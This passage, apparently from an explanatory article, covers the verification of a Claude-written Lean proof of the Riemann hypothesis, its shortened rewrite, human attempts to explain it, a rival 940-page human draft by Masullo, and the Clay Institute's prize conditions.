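On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions that Claude had written. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and the more readable one about 300,000. Sernau replaced definitions with their full contents to get one long, flat proof, simplified what he could, and repackaged the result. This let him remove repetition across thousands of files. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

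The Liquid Tensor Experiment, which people wrote themselves, has 72,661 lines by the same count. The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as long, so most of the first version's length came from how Claude had written it. The first version took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the shortened one takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer with mathlib already compiled.

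Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November. Its five theorems are identical to the original ones, and six kernels accepted it. He had to run comparator without its sandbox, but Sutherland reached the same verdict with the sandbox. The second proof also makes it less likely that the first depended on an undiscovered bug, because a trick hidden in 17 million lines would have had to survive a thorough rewrite and another round of checks. The evidence would be stronger if the second proof had not also come from Claude.

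Nobody has to trust Sernau's rewriting, because the checkers examined the result from scratch. But the shorter proof is still code. ITHome reports that, according to the proof's authors, no mathematician has read it through and no paper accompanies it.

### Attempts to explain the proof

Rubinstein is writing a guide to the argument for the zeta function alone, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, from 22 November, has 265 pages. It shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality about prime powers, then reduces the inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

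*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a much shorter account, appeared on 2 December. It derives the hypothesis from an average of a weighted prime sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, but Holtz states that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

Both accounts explain why a bound on sums over primes implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the bound is true, which is the hard part. Two longer texts attempt the whole argument: a 1,155-page one by Naskręcki and a 1,687-page one from the rh-lean-roadmap project. AI wrote much of both, and no one has independently reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz.

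### The rival proof

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. The draft takes a completely different approach and aims at a more general result for Hecke *L*-functions, a family that includes Dirichlet's. Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading the manuscript for months and considered it credible and without major gaps.

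On page 522 of the draft, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. He called the paper "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination" in a statement that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces from a press report. Conrad explained that if they had said nothing, people would have concluded that human creativity needs AI.

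About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the argument that they found with the help of AI models. He gave no details and took no position on whether Masullo's strategy works. Alpöge's theorems don't settle this either, since a flawed argument can reach a true conclusion.

Masullo can explain what he is trying to do, but other mathematicians may need months to decide whether he has done it. It took a day to establish that Alpöge's proof was very probably correct, though nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

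### Is a formal check enough?

The formal check is enough to accept the Riemann hypothesis as true. The statement is short and was in print before the proof existed, and several programs in different languages accepted every step. James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain" on the day of the announcement, before most of the checks had finished. The Kepler referees needed years to reach a similar figure. Referees could hardly have checked 17 million lines more reliably.

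The checks are also immediately useful because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who relies on one of these results needs to know that the hypothesis is true, but not why. The dispute over Mochizuki's work shows how long mathematicians can wait for an answer without a formal check when experts disagree about a single step.

Critics of this kind of publication mostly want mathematical understanding, which the checkers can't supply. Hardly anyone doubted the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians wanted the proof mainly for its ideas. Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. The mathematician Hector Pasten hopes for a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections are still only partial. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims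 Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he said a correct proof would complete the dictionary if people understood it.

Conrad's objection is harder to judge. An author who releases a proof without understanding it leaves other people to explain it, and may still get most of the credit. But Alpöge was open about how much he had yet to learn, and publishing the code let others start work immediately. The first guide appeared within a day, and a proof less than a hundredth as long appeared within five days. Both would probably have come much later if he had waited until he understood it all.

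The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and the mathematical community has generally accepted it. According to IANS, the publication must be a peer-reviewed journal. The same rules apply to Navier–Stokes. They give people time to study a proof and use its ideas. Alpöge plans to write the argument up properly and give talks about it. An archive of Lean code on a personal website is not a journal article, so the two-year wait has not begun.
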